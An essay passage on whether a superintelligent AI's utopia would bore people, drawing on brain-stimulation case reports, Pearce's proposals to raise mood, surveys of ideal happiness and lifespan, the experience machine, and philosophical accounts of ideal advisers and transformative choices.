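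The same concern applies to boredom if it helps people recognize when to try something else. Cameron can notice injuries by smell or sight instead of pain, though sometimes too late. A person who never felt bored could presumably still work out that they had learned nothing in the last few years, but they might also realize it late.

### A patient who asked to be a little happier

Deep brain stimulation can change somebody's mood in seconds. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin, and a doctor can then adjust the current. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After his battery needed replacing, the neurologist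 Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10:

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he said he felt fine but asked for a higher setting, to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and told him that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The man eventually stopped coming to checkups.

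Nothing in his life changed during the test, yet his rating of his well-being went from one end of the scale to the other. This is strong evidence that mood can depend on the state of a brain circuit as well as on circumstances. However, he spent only a short time at 4 volts, so nobody knows whether he would still have rated it at 10 after a year at that voltage.

His request for more after only one day may not support the habituation argument, because he could have had reasons other than getting used to 3 volts. He had just experienced 4 volts, and Allen Parducci's theory predicts that a new best experience makes an ordinary state seem worse. He may also have reasoned, sensibly, that 10 is better than normal.

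Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 article, *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They didn't think raising somebody's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they saw no good evidence that it benefits people. It was also expensive, at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. A superintelligent AI could probably remove the expense. It would still have to find out whether the happiness lasted and how it affected the rest of a person's life.

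In *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, Schermer discusses another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who was very happy with stimulation even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms. Her case suggests that stimulation can make people happier without relieving the symptoms it was meant to treat.

Stimulating other parts of the brain seems to relieve misery without adding much pleasure. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano treated people with severe depression by stimulating area 25, a small region that is active when people are sad. Their first patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. It vanished when they turned off the current. Over the following months, some patients' depression lifted, but they did not become euphoric. Mayberg says she brings people from minus 10 to 0, and any further improvement is up to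 them.

One of Mayberg's patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel high. Mayberg had to explain that the electrodes would do nothing more and that the patient would have to decide what to do with her life. People in a utopia might be in the same position. Even if a cure for depression let them take an interest in things, they would still need something interesting to do.

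### Wanting more current without enjoying it more

In 1986 the journal Pain published the case of a middle-aged American woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and a device that let her control the current. She found the stimulation erotic, particularly near full power. Over the next two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and spent whole days stimulating herself, even though it sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. By the time her family persuaded her to get help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

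She may seem to have found a pleasure that never faded, which is how the philosopher David Pearce describes rats with electrodes in their reward systems. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) notes that such a rat will press a lever for days to receive the current, preferring it to food, sleep and sex. He takes this as a sign that the experience is wonderful, and says the rat neither gets bored nor needs a low to appreciate the high.

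But pressing a lever shows wanting, which isn't the same as liking. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that partly separate brain systems produce the two, and that dopamine, a chemical messenger important in the reward system, contributes much more to wanting than to liking. If that is right, an electrode could make a rat press a lever thousands of times for something it barely enjoys. The American woman said stimulation felt good, so she must have liked it to some extent, at least at first, but her two years of pressing don't show that she liked it as much at the end.

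The German patient provides better evidence of liking because he told his doctor how he felt at each setting. His request for more current the next day is evidence only of what he wanted. An AI following CEV should distinguish wanting from liking, since a world where people demanded more of the same thing every day might look like a great success while giving them very little pleasure.

Researchers disagree about how common this problem would be. Mayberg expects that stimulating the reward system would leave doctors with patients "who demand more and more current." The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating a nearby pathway, told Frank that he had never seen even mild mania in those patients. At worst, too much current had caused a tingling sensation, like having drunk too much coffee. Part of the difference may be that doctors controlled his patients' stimulation,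 while the American woman had her own button.

### Cheerful people and manic people

Some people are usually in a good mood without brain electrodes. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in well-being is genetic by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose well-being correlates at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins. The simplest method doubles the difference, which gives a heritability of 36%, within the usual range of 30% to 40%. This method assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.

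These studies are evidence against the third premise if "altered" means outside the human range, because some people are born with a better chance of being cheerful. But they don't show whether the most cheerful people would stay content in a world where nothing went wrong, or how often they get bored.

Psychiatrists sometimes call people "hyperthymic" if they are very cheerful and energetic for most of their lives without being manic. Mania is a much less attractive model for a utopia. Pearce writes that manic people may hardly sleep, think chaotically, waste their money and develop religious delusions, and that some are angry or frightened instead of happy. He also says that manic euphoria very rarely lasts indefinitely, and that in bipolar disorder it alternates with despair.

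Someone in the middle of a euphoric episode may see nothing wrong. Pearce compares telling them otherwise to telling a person in heaven that there has been a mistake. Their approval of the mood is nearly worthless as evidence to an AI asking about it, because the mood has also affected their judgment. Cameron seems very different, since she held a demanding job for years and could recognize other people's distress even though she didn't share it.

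### Pearce's higher scale

Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. His main proposal is to raise people's mood set point and keep the ups and downs, rather than put everyone in the same state of ecstasy all day, although he would let people choose that. Alexander explains the proposal with a scale from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy). People would live between +50 and +150, so their worst moments would be as good as our best ones. They would still adapt to good and bad events, but around a higher average.

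In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, a manifesto from July 2026, Pearce models the first stage on the happiest people alive who aren't manic. He would offer all prospective parents embryo screening and gene editing to produce happier children. For adults, he has long put his hopes in drugs. His 1995 example is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, though most hadn't been depressed, and Pearce says the effect didn't wear off. He denies that they were simply glad to be well, but recovering from tuberculosis could also have made them happier, and he describes no comparison group.

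The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026) explains why the group, which Michael Sparks founded in 2023 after conversations with Pearce, gave up on a more direct attempt to reproduce Cameron's biology in adults. One FAAH-blocking drug raised anandamide about tenfold without relieving arthritis pain, whereas Cameron's level was only 70% above normal. The group also argues that her brain developed with her mutations, so changing an adult's blood chemistry wouldn't reproduce the result. It adds that its old approach might have sedated people instead of helping them flourish.

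The point about development is plausible but unproven. If it is right, Pearce's plan for embryos could work even though his plan for adults doesn't, and such a utopia would do little for the people alive when it began. The Far Out Initiative now wants to use ultrasound on four brain circuits involved in chronic suffering, to quiet constant background distress while preserving people's responses to real threats. It is still raising money for that work.

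### Whether boredom would survive

Raising everyone's mood could still let boredom prompt people to change activities, if it raised the value of every activity by the same amount. By the measure that Agrawal and colleagues borrow, the woman who was bored with chess valued another evening of it at 1.32 and an evening with the guitar at 1.46. If a higher set point adds 100 to both, she still values the guitar by 0.14 more, and she still switches. Pearce seems to have this kind of change in mind when he says that people could keep preferring Mozart to Morrissey.

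Suppose instead that a drug doubles her enjoyment of each activity, from 1 to 2 for chess and from 0.5 to 1 for the guitar, but doesn't change the value of what she learns. The totals are now 2.32 and 1.96, so she keeps playing chess. By the same formula, she would play for about 570 more evenings before picking up the guitar again. She would enjoy those evenings but explore much less.

A third possibility is that the top of the scale can't be raised. On the 0-to-10 scale of Rayo and Becker's fruit gatherer, one extra fruit made a difference of 0.25, and the smallest difference she could notice was 0.1. If engineers raised the bottom of her scale to 7 and left the top at 10, one extra fruit would feel only 0.075 better, and she would no longer notice it. The German patient at 4 volts had a similar problem, since good news could hardly have raised a rating of 10. Pearce therefore has to raise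 the top of the scale as well as the bottom, and none of these cases shows that this can be done.

If Pearce succeeded, people might lose the unpleasantness of boredom but still tend to move on. He imagines beings who live between +70 and +100 and don't want to return to the +60s, because that would be like watching paint dry. So he seems to expect them to find some things dull by comparison, even things better than anything we have felt. Feeling bored is unpleasant by definition, so perhaps we shouldn't call this boredom, but it could still prompt them to move on.

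Pearce also argues that more dopamine makes people more motivated and widens the range of things they find worth doing. That would help protect them against a life like Peer's at his lathe. But if dopamine mainly increases wanting, people might take up one project after another without enjoying any of them more. A successful treatment would have to increase liking too, and researchers would need to measure wanting and liking separately.

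### How much a handful of cases can show

The cases support Pearce's proposal less than they seem to. Researchers noticed Cameron because she needed no painkillers and was doing well at 66. People with the same mutations would never have reached that clinic if they had died young from an unnoticed injury, and would have had no reason to go if their feelings were ordinary. The people in UK Biobank may have ordinary feelings. The American woman's doctors probably wrote about her because her treatment had gone so wrong. We can't estimate from such cases how often a change to the brain would produce lasting contentment and how often it would produce compulsion.

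One good case can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Cameron is fairly good evidence that a person can live an ordinary life with very little distress and remain kind, active and interested in other people. That makes Pearce's first stage more believable, but it isn't evidence that every moment of a life could be better than our best. She has also had a job and people who needed her, so we can't tell how she would feel after a century in a utopia.

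Pearce no longer promises that people would come through the later stages unchanged. He once said, in a passage Alexander quotes, that people could keep as much of their "existing preference architecture" as they pleased. In the 2026 manifesto, Pearce calls such reassurances "just verbiage" and tells the reader, "You'll become a different creature." He doesn't think this matters, though people who wanted the utopia for themselves might disagree. His concession applies mainly to superhuman bliss and the loss of old memories, and much less to a gloomy person who becomes as cheerful as the happiest people alive today.

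## What people say they want from a perfect world

Pearce proposes raising people's ordinary mood above anything they have felt so far. But when researchers ask people how happy they would choose to be, most choose less than the maximum, and many would keep some sadness. An AI following CEV would start from wishes like these, even if the world it eventually chose was quite different.

### Ideal levels of happiness

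For *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27. People chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. For happiness, 0 meant only sadness and 100 meant only happiness. For pleasure, 100 meant pleasure that never stopped.

The average answers were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, fewer than one person in ten chose 100 for happiness, but more than a third chose it for health. People could also write in any IQ, and they asked for about 123 on average, compared with a population average of 100. "They wanted about 75% of a good thing," Hornsey said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*.

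The answers suggest that many people would still call a world perfect if it had some sadness in it. They don't show that one LessWrong commenter was right to think a perfect place would need horrible events. Someone who chose 75 may only have been thinking of missing a friend who has moved away, and the researchers didn't ask whether people thought sadness keeps happiness fresh.

Hornsey and colleagues expected lower ideals in cultures that they call holistic, where traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Taoism teach that good and bad depend on each other and that everything changes. In the second survey, the average ideal was about 72 in six such places and 78 in the rest. These are some of the results, with the five 0-to-100 scales averaged together:

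| | Average ideal | Median ideal lifespan, aging normally | Median ideal lifespan, with eternal youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 84 | 85 | 110 |
| Indonesia | 82 | 80 | 100 |
| United States | 81 | 95 | 250 |
| Peru | 75 | 88.5 | 500 |
| Germany | 72 | 90 | 150 |
| Japan | 71 | 85 | 100 |
| South Korea | 64 | 88 | 100 |

People in some cultures avoid the ends of any rating scale, which could produce a pattern like this. Hornsey and colleagues doubt this explanation because ideals for society barely differed between the two groups of cultures, and because Indonesians and Filipinos gave some of the highest answers. But they didn't measure holistic thinking directly, and it can't fully explain the pattern, since Germans and Poles gave answers almost as low as the Japanese.

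*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) analyzed how satisfied with life nearly 13,000 people in 49 countries thought an "ideal or perfect person" would be. In Germany, 86% chose "very happy" or higher, while in Bhutan 81.5% chose something lower. Across all the countries, only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter of people had room to become happier but said they didn't want to be.

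The two results for Germany may both be right, because the questions were different. A German who would like to be thoroughly satisfied with her life might also want it to include some sadness. And answers about a perfect person may reflect what people admire rather than what they want for themselves. An AI that relied on only one of these surveys could therefore badly misjudge what Germans want.

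### How long people would like to live

Hornsey and colleagues also asked people how long they would choose to live. The median answer was 90 years if they aged normally and 120 if they could take a pill that kept them young. With the pill, 29.3% of people in the first survey wrote "forever". Most people therefore asked for far less time than they would probably have if they never aged.

The national medians with the pill are unstable, so we shouldn't read much into any one of them. Peru's was 150 years in the first survey and 500 in the second, while China's fell from about 200 to 120. Individuals may still have had settled views. If nearly half of a country wants about a century and nearly half wants thousands of years, a few people in the middle decide the median.

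*Utopic Nightmares* mentions eternal boredom as a common argument against longer lives, but we can't tell from these answers how many people had it in mind. Hornsey and colleagues don't report people's reasons, which could also include religious belief or a feeling that a century is a fair share. *Too healthy for your own good?*, an article on the life-extension site Lifespan.io, suggests that people may have imagined being the only one with the pill. If so, they may have refused it because they didn't want to outlive their families and friends, rather than because they expected to be bored. A better survey would offer the pill to their families and friends too.

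### The experience machine

Other people also seem to matter a great deal in studies of the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. The machine gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and while inside they don't know that none of it is real. It can include random events to make life there unpredictable. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that this shows they care about more than how their lives feel.

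Most people surveyed refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) reports that 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's version of the scenario. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 71% refused in a shorter version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. But about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study seemed to reject part of the scenario. For example, some people worry that the machine will break down, although the scenario rules this out.

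The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the lives they had, so in a 2010 paper he reversed the starting point. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells the story, a man comes to your door, apologizes that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If people mainly value reality, most should say yes.

When De Brigard told 24 students that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only three chose it. This is weak evidence that people are attached to their present lives, because avoiding prison is a good reason to stay in the machine. Another version is more informative because it said only that the real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% chose to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith ran a similar test with a more varied group in two countries, and 71% stayed.

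Status quo bias is an undue preference for how things already are. It isn't limited to strange thought experiments. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four classic tests of it with more than 600 Americans and found strong support in three, including one about choosing investments. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks this bias and a dislike of risk may together explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

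Weijers's results suggest that the bias is only part of the explanation. He rewrote the story in stages, and the share of students choosing reality fell by 40 percentage points. Removing distractions accounted for 16 of those points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and making the starting point neutral for the other 12. He concluded that students' answers to the fully revised story gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

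Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have lost everybody they knew by unplugging. That would be a serious loss even to someone with no attachment to the status quo itself. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), 140 Americans considered a machine in which each person would be alone with imitations of other people, and 42% thought that accepting it would be best for them. Another 101 heard the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and 68% of this group would accept.

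Much of what people call reality may be the company of particular people. A utopia that moved everyone into their own private paradise could fail by this standard even if nobody was ever bored. One that kept families and friends together might seem much less frightening than Nozick's machine. The remaining third, who would stay outside even with everyone they loved gone, may value reality itself or may distrust the offer.

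The reversed stories also suggest that people's answers would change after they moved in. Someone who refuses a utopia today might refuse just as firmly to leave it ten years later. An AI following CEV couldn't simply ask the second person whether the first one was wrong, because both may be attached to whatever they have. It would have to separate that attachment from wishes that hold up from either starting point, such as the wish not to lose one's children. (Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord's reversal test uses a similar idea.)

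### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Many people have read about an imaginary perfect society and disliked it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopias, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

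Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which people need for jokes, friendships and achievement. They sound homogeneous because it is hard to describe millions of people living differently. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list. His example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky pictures himself playing tennis half-heartedly and wondering what it is all for.

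That describes the feeling behind the habituation argument well, but it is a reaction to a summary of a novel. Karnofsky's ratings also can't show how much of the problem was dullness, because the three faults are his own explanation and people may have rated a utopia low for its politics. The description that emphasized government got very low ratings, even though most of the raters were on the political left.

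The most popular description let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. It also promised that everybody would be rich, fulfilled and surrounded by good friends, which would make almost any description more popular. But a version without that promise still came third, so the freedom itself seems to have appealed to people. This fits Yudkowsky's preference for a few background rules over a plan for everyone's day.

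People were much more enthusiastic about individual improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky says that "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" each scored at least 4.5. He concludes that people can agree on many of the steps but are uneasy about a world that is too many steps away. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks the present would horrify people from the past, but he adds that someone who lived through the changes one at a time might be fine with them.

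In Yudkowsky's terms, each step is a short distance even when the whole journey is long. If so, people's dislike of a finished utopia is a reason to let them approach it gradually. Small steps can still lead somewhere terrible, so an AI would also need to check the destination.

### Mistakes or considered wishes

People may give these modest answers because they haven't thought very hard about perfection and can't picture it. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* had heard that people tend to say about ten times their current income would be enough, whatever they earn. The people Hornsey and colleagues asked also gave answers fairly close to present life, choosing an IQ that many people already have and a lifespan that a few people reach. In *A think-aloud study exploring the application of composite time trade-off*, people in China compared descriptions of mental well-being. One man said a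 shorter time in the ideal state would be enough for him because he had so rarely felt that way that he couldn't imagine such a life.

The answers about health support this reading. Many people chose less than complete health, though it is hard to see what they would gain from it, and the Lifespan.io writer asks whether anyone has ever felt too healthy. If they chose less than 100 out of modesty, or because 100 seemed unrealistic, they may have done the same for happiness. People are also poor judges of what they will enjoy. For example, students wrongly expected commercials to spoil a comedy.

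Some modest ideals may rest on false beliefs. Krys and colleagues describe people who are wary of happiness because they think it makes misfortune more likely. An AI working out what people would want if they knew more should disregard that wariness if happiness has no such effect. Other people think that pursuing happiness makes a person worse or leads them to neglect others. That view is partly moral and might well survive greater knowledge. Mosca and Boer (2025), in a cross-cultural study of how conditions in a society relate to its ideals of happiness, found that more religious societies idealize happiness less. In those societies, the result of extrapolation might depend on whether the religion is true.

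The other reading is that people know what they are asking for. Paul Bain, who worked on the study with Hornsey, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* that the vast majority want more happiness than sadness but don't want to get rid of sadness. There are good reasons to keep it. A woman whose brother dies may want to grieve for him, and would be appalled if someone offered to make her cheerful at the funeral. Her wish has nothing to do with keeping later pleasures fresh, and she would probably still hold it if she knew more and thought faster.

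Hornsey and colleagues' data offer some conflicting hints about whether modest ideals come from ignorance or wisdom. Education made almost no difference to how much people asked for, though we might expect educated people to ask for more if ignorance were the reason. Older people asked for slightly more than younger people, when we might expect wisdom to make them ask for less. Neither comparison is a good test, since a degree isn't the kind of knowledge CEV involves and older people also grew up in a different time.

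Each reading is probably right about some of the answers. The wish to be able to grieve seems considered, while a health score of 80 looks more like a habit of answering surveys. The AI should give much less weight to the exact numbers than to the reasons behind them, which these surveys mostly don't record. It may not need to choose a lifespan for everyone, because if people can stay young for as long as they like and die when they choose, those who want 120 years and those who want 5,000 can both have what they want.

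Sadness is harder to leave to choice, because a grieving person might switch it off and regret it later. Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with doors to several utopias, including one of constant pleasure. People choose in advance whether to remember that they can leave at any time, or to forget and find themselves back in the waiting room after ten years. Someone could similarly ask the AI beforehand not to let her turn off her grief during the first year, though she might change her mind, like Alexander's climber in the crevasse.

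## Whether the utopia is for present people or for those they would become

Someone who asks an AI in advance not to let her switch off her grief doesn't trust the person she will be next month to make that decision. The last premise of the habituation argument, that a utopia for altered brains is not a utopia for us, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Whether the premise is true depends on whether a utopia needs the approval of present people or of the people they would become.

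### Thirty treatments for Ruth

Suppose that when Ruth's life improves permanently, such as when she moves to a house by the sea, her extra delight halves in a year. When she is 40, an AI offers her a treatment that makes such delight last 10% longer, and it repeats the offer every ten years. The first treatment adds about five weeks. After ten treatments the delight takes 2.6 years to halve, and after thirty, when Ruth is 330, it takes about 17 years. The AI could instead give her all thirty treatments at once when she is 40.

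One answer is that a utopia must suit people as they are. They are the people the AI is meant to help, and replacing their standards with better ones seems to help somebody else. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, by the philosopher Robert Noggle, describes the intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Yudkowsky recommends a similar rule between friends, though he thinks AI needs different precautions. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people predict one another's wishes badly and are too fond of interfering. But suiting people as they are can't mean that they must never change, because a world fitted to someone's tastes at 20 might bore her at 70 even if nobody altered her brain.

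Perhaps a utopia should suit people's extrapolated selves instead. Those selves know more, and if people really will become like them, they are the ones who will live there. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, argues that how good a life is for you depends only on how you feel about it while leading it. If Ruth loves her life after thirty treatments, on this view it hardly matters that today's Ruth finds it odd. But almost any life passes this test if the AI can also choose the mind that leads it, as with Peer, who loves making table legs.

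A third possibility is that utopia is a path along which present people change by steps they endorse. Ruth has one treatment, lives with it for ten years, and then decides whether to have another or go back. People usually change this way, like the woman who had come to love birdwatching by seventy. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested something similar for everybody, in which the AI would offer several plans for the next five years, people would pick one, and five years later they would choose again. The same commenter doubted that our fishlike ancestors would have agreed to become us in a single step.

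The philosopher David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* gives another reason to prefer a gradual path. He argues that the value of a life depends on the order of its events as well as on how good each moment is, so it matters whether a life is improving. Ruth's slow progress might then be worth more to her than the same result overnight. A hedonist could reply that an upward trend matters only if it makes her feel better along the way.

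The three answers would treat Ruth differently:

| What utopia must suit | First treatment | All thirty tonight | One every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as they are | Yes, if she wants it once she understands it | Only if she would welcome the result now | As far as today's Ruth would wish to go |
| Extrapolated selves | Yes, if they recommend it | Yes, if they recommend it | Perhaps needlessly slow |
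| A path of endorsed steps | Yes, if she agrees | No | Yes, as long as she keeps agreeing |

The path seems best to me​thodical people and cautious ones, but it has a flaw.

 

By the time Ruth approves the tenth treatment, the first nine have already changed her. After thirty, she could end up with a life she would have hated at the start, even though she approved of each treatment at the time. People who drink a little more every year may likewise approve of every glass. The AI could guard against this by asking today's Ruth about the end result as well as the next treatment, and by checking whether the later Ruth would still choose the treatments after a year without them. If both say yes, the utopia seems to be for both of them.

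Ruth could also agree to the first treatment without knowing about a side effect that would matter to her. In the simple model of surprise, a single number determines how fast both delight and disappointment fade. If each treatment changed that number, it would also prolong her grief for a friend, and after all thirty treatments, her grief at its worst would take about 17 times as long to fall by half.

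### What an ideal adviser does

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of that person, would advise. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with an ordinary man, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has unlimited imagination, reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants, and knows everything about his own body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

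Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, can see that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, happens to want clear liquids, so he drinks them and perks up while Lonnie stays listless. For Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration and the rest of his condition, not because Lonnie-Plus would advise them. Those same facts explain the advice.

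The commenter who corrected Kruel about films also distinguished what an informed self wants for itself from what it would recommend to its less informed self. Railton had drawn the same distinction in a footnote 25 years earlier. His A+ already has all the information, so he wants no more for himself, but he may still want A to seek some. Similarly, Ruth-Plus, who knows how a murder mystery ends, can tell Ruth to see it without revealing the ending.

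In another footnote, Railton ties a person's good to a particular time. What is good for Ruth at 40 or at 330 depends on what she is like at that age. Her advisers at those two ages might disagree about the treatments, and Railton leaves aside the questions that arise when interests change over time, so his theory helps more with the murder mystery than with premise four.

### An adviser who has tried everything

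Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the writer Gwern, sets out Sobel's reasoning as a series of choices. An adviser who hasn't lived a life may not know what it is like. If she lives many lives in turn and remembers them all, she can't experience the later ones as an ordinary person would. After a life as a violinist, for example, she couldn't find out how it feels to hear a violin for the first time. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts may depend on which lives she has in mind at the time.

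The adviser who remembers everything would be an especially poor judge of boredom. Loeb (1995) objects that living one life after another could leave an adviser bored, bitter or indifferent. If she then warned Ruth that a life of music and friendship was tedious, she might only be describing her own fatigue after ten thousand such lives. This improves on Kruel's worry because it applies even when the adviser is trying to judge on Ruth's behalf. Railton accepts that giving people so much knowledge may disturb the wishes we hoped to discover, and says we would have to allow for that.

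Gwern replies that Sobel treats the adviser too much like a human being, and that a sufficiently powerful mind needn't tire or be driven mad by difficult choices, as Sobel suggests it might. Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis that a judge could assess a person's life accurately without adopting that person's point of view. This seems right for boredom, at least in part. A teacher can tell that a lesson will bore six-year-olds without being bored by it, or even remembering what it was like to be six.

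Gwern also rejects the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake, since any moral theory would fail it. Stephen Campbell, in another 2006 thesis that Gwern summarizes, settles for a rough ranking. His adviser compares lives two at a time and awards points, say two for a win and one for a tie. If she can't separate life X from Y, or Y from Z, but clearly prefers X to Z, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. One reader of Gwern's post thought that when informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, we could call the lives incomparable. That isn't a problem for a utopia, because if nobody can say whether sailing or mathematics would make the better life for Ruth, she can choose.

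An AI following CEV may not need to rank all possible lives. To avoid a boring world, it may need only a reasonably good forecast of whether Ruth will be sick of a particular plan by its tenth year. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the criticisms by Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati.

### Why Ruth should take the advice

Even a perfect forecast might not give the adviser any authority. Rosati (1995) argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and an ideal adviser may care about different things. Norlin's 1995 review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* uses the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. But if the woman has none, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than an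 imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it.

The same could happen with boredom. Fifty imagined years of reflection might make Ruth-Plus so serene that she recommends a quiet life by the sea. If the real Ruth likes being restless, that recommendation seems to be for somebody else, but if she hates being restless, she has a reason of her own to listen. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, allows for this difference by counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be among their motives. CEV similarly depends on what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be.

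Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. We can compare licorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change our tastes. Comparing a life of close attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity is harder, because each life needs a different kind of person to appreciate it. She argues that anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that Rosati's objections apply only to advisers who know everything, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knew everything the person being advised could know.

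That suggestion applies well to boredom. Ruth can learn that ten years of ease would leave her miserable, but she may not be able to understand what makes a mind thousands of times larger than hers content. Advice that depends on understanding this should count for less.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would appeal to improved desires rather than actual ones. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. A test of someone's favorite ice cream might have her cleanse her palate before each flavor, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one, but the result still depends entirely on her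 taste.

This is a good reason to correct Ruth's false beliefs about a life of ease, but a much weaker one for changing her temperament. Correcting her beliefs helps her find the life she would like best, whereas changing her temperament may only change which life that is. If she has asked for a different temperament, that request needs its own justification.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees why people find the theory attractive, since they often ask themselves what they would think if they understood something better. But he worries that it is circular, gives no definite answer, and makes people too passive about their own values. Suppose one version of Ruth spends fifty years reflecting at sea and comes back prizing adventure, while another spends them in a monastery and comes back prizing calm. It is hard to say which is the real Ruth-Plus.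 Carlsmith concludes that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and can decide how much authority to give to imagined versions of themselves, but that no single version has authority automatically.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of circularity by first asking what definition of wisdom someone would choose if she knew more and thought faster, rather than if she were wiser. We can then ask what definition she would choose if she were wiser by that definition, and repeat until the answer stops changing. Different starting points might still lead to different final answers, which he accepted provided that each led to a good place to live. For Ruth, this would mean that both adventure and calm were acceptable, and that she would have to choose between them herself.

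### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful but that a human can't understand what it is like. People usually make big decisions by imagining how each option would feel and picking the one they prefer. Paul argues that this method fails here because you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one may change what you prefer. She thinks the same is true of some real choices, such as having a first child.

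Having all thirty treatments tonight might be this sort of choice. Having one probably isn't, because Ruth has enjoyed things for an extra five weeks before and knows roughly what it is like. Small steps reduce Paul's problem but don't remove it, since Ruth at 40 may be unable to imagine the last one. An AI could also forecast how she would feel, but its forecast would have the same problem as the vampires' recommendation, because people would report being glad whether they had grown or been brainwashed.

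Paul suggests that people can make such choices to find out what the new life is like and who they will become. This could appeal to someone who has tired of everything else. But it is a much better reason for a reversible change than for a permanent one, since her curiosity might be satisfied within a week.

### Tests for a change of mind

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in a 2006 paper on enhancing human intelligence. If people think it would be bad to increase something, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, they may just be attached to how things are.

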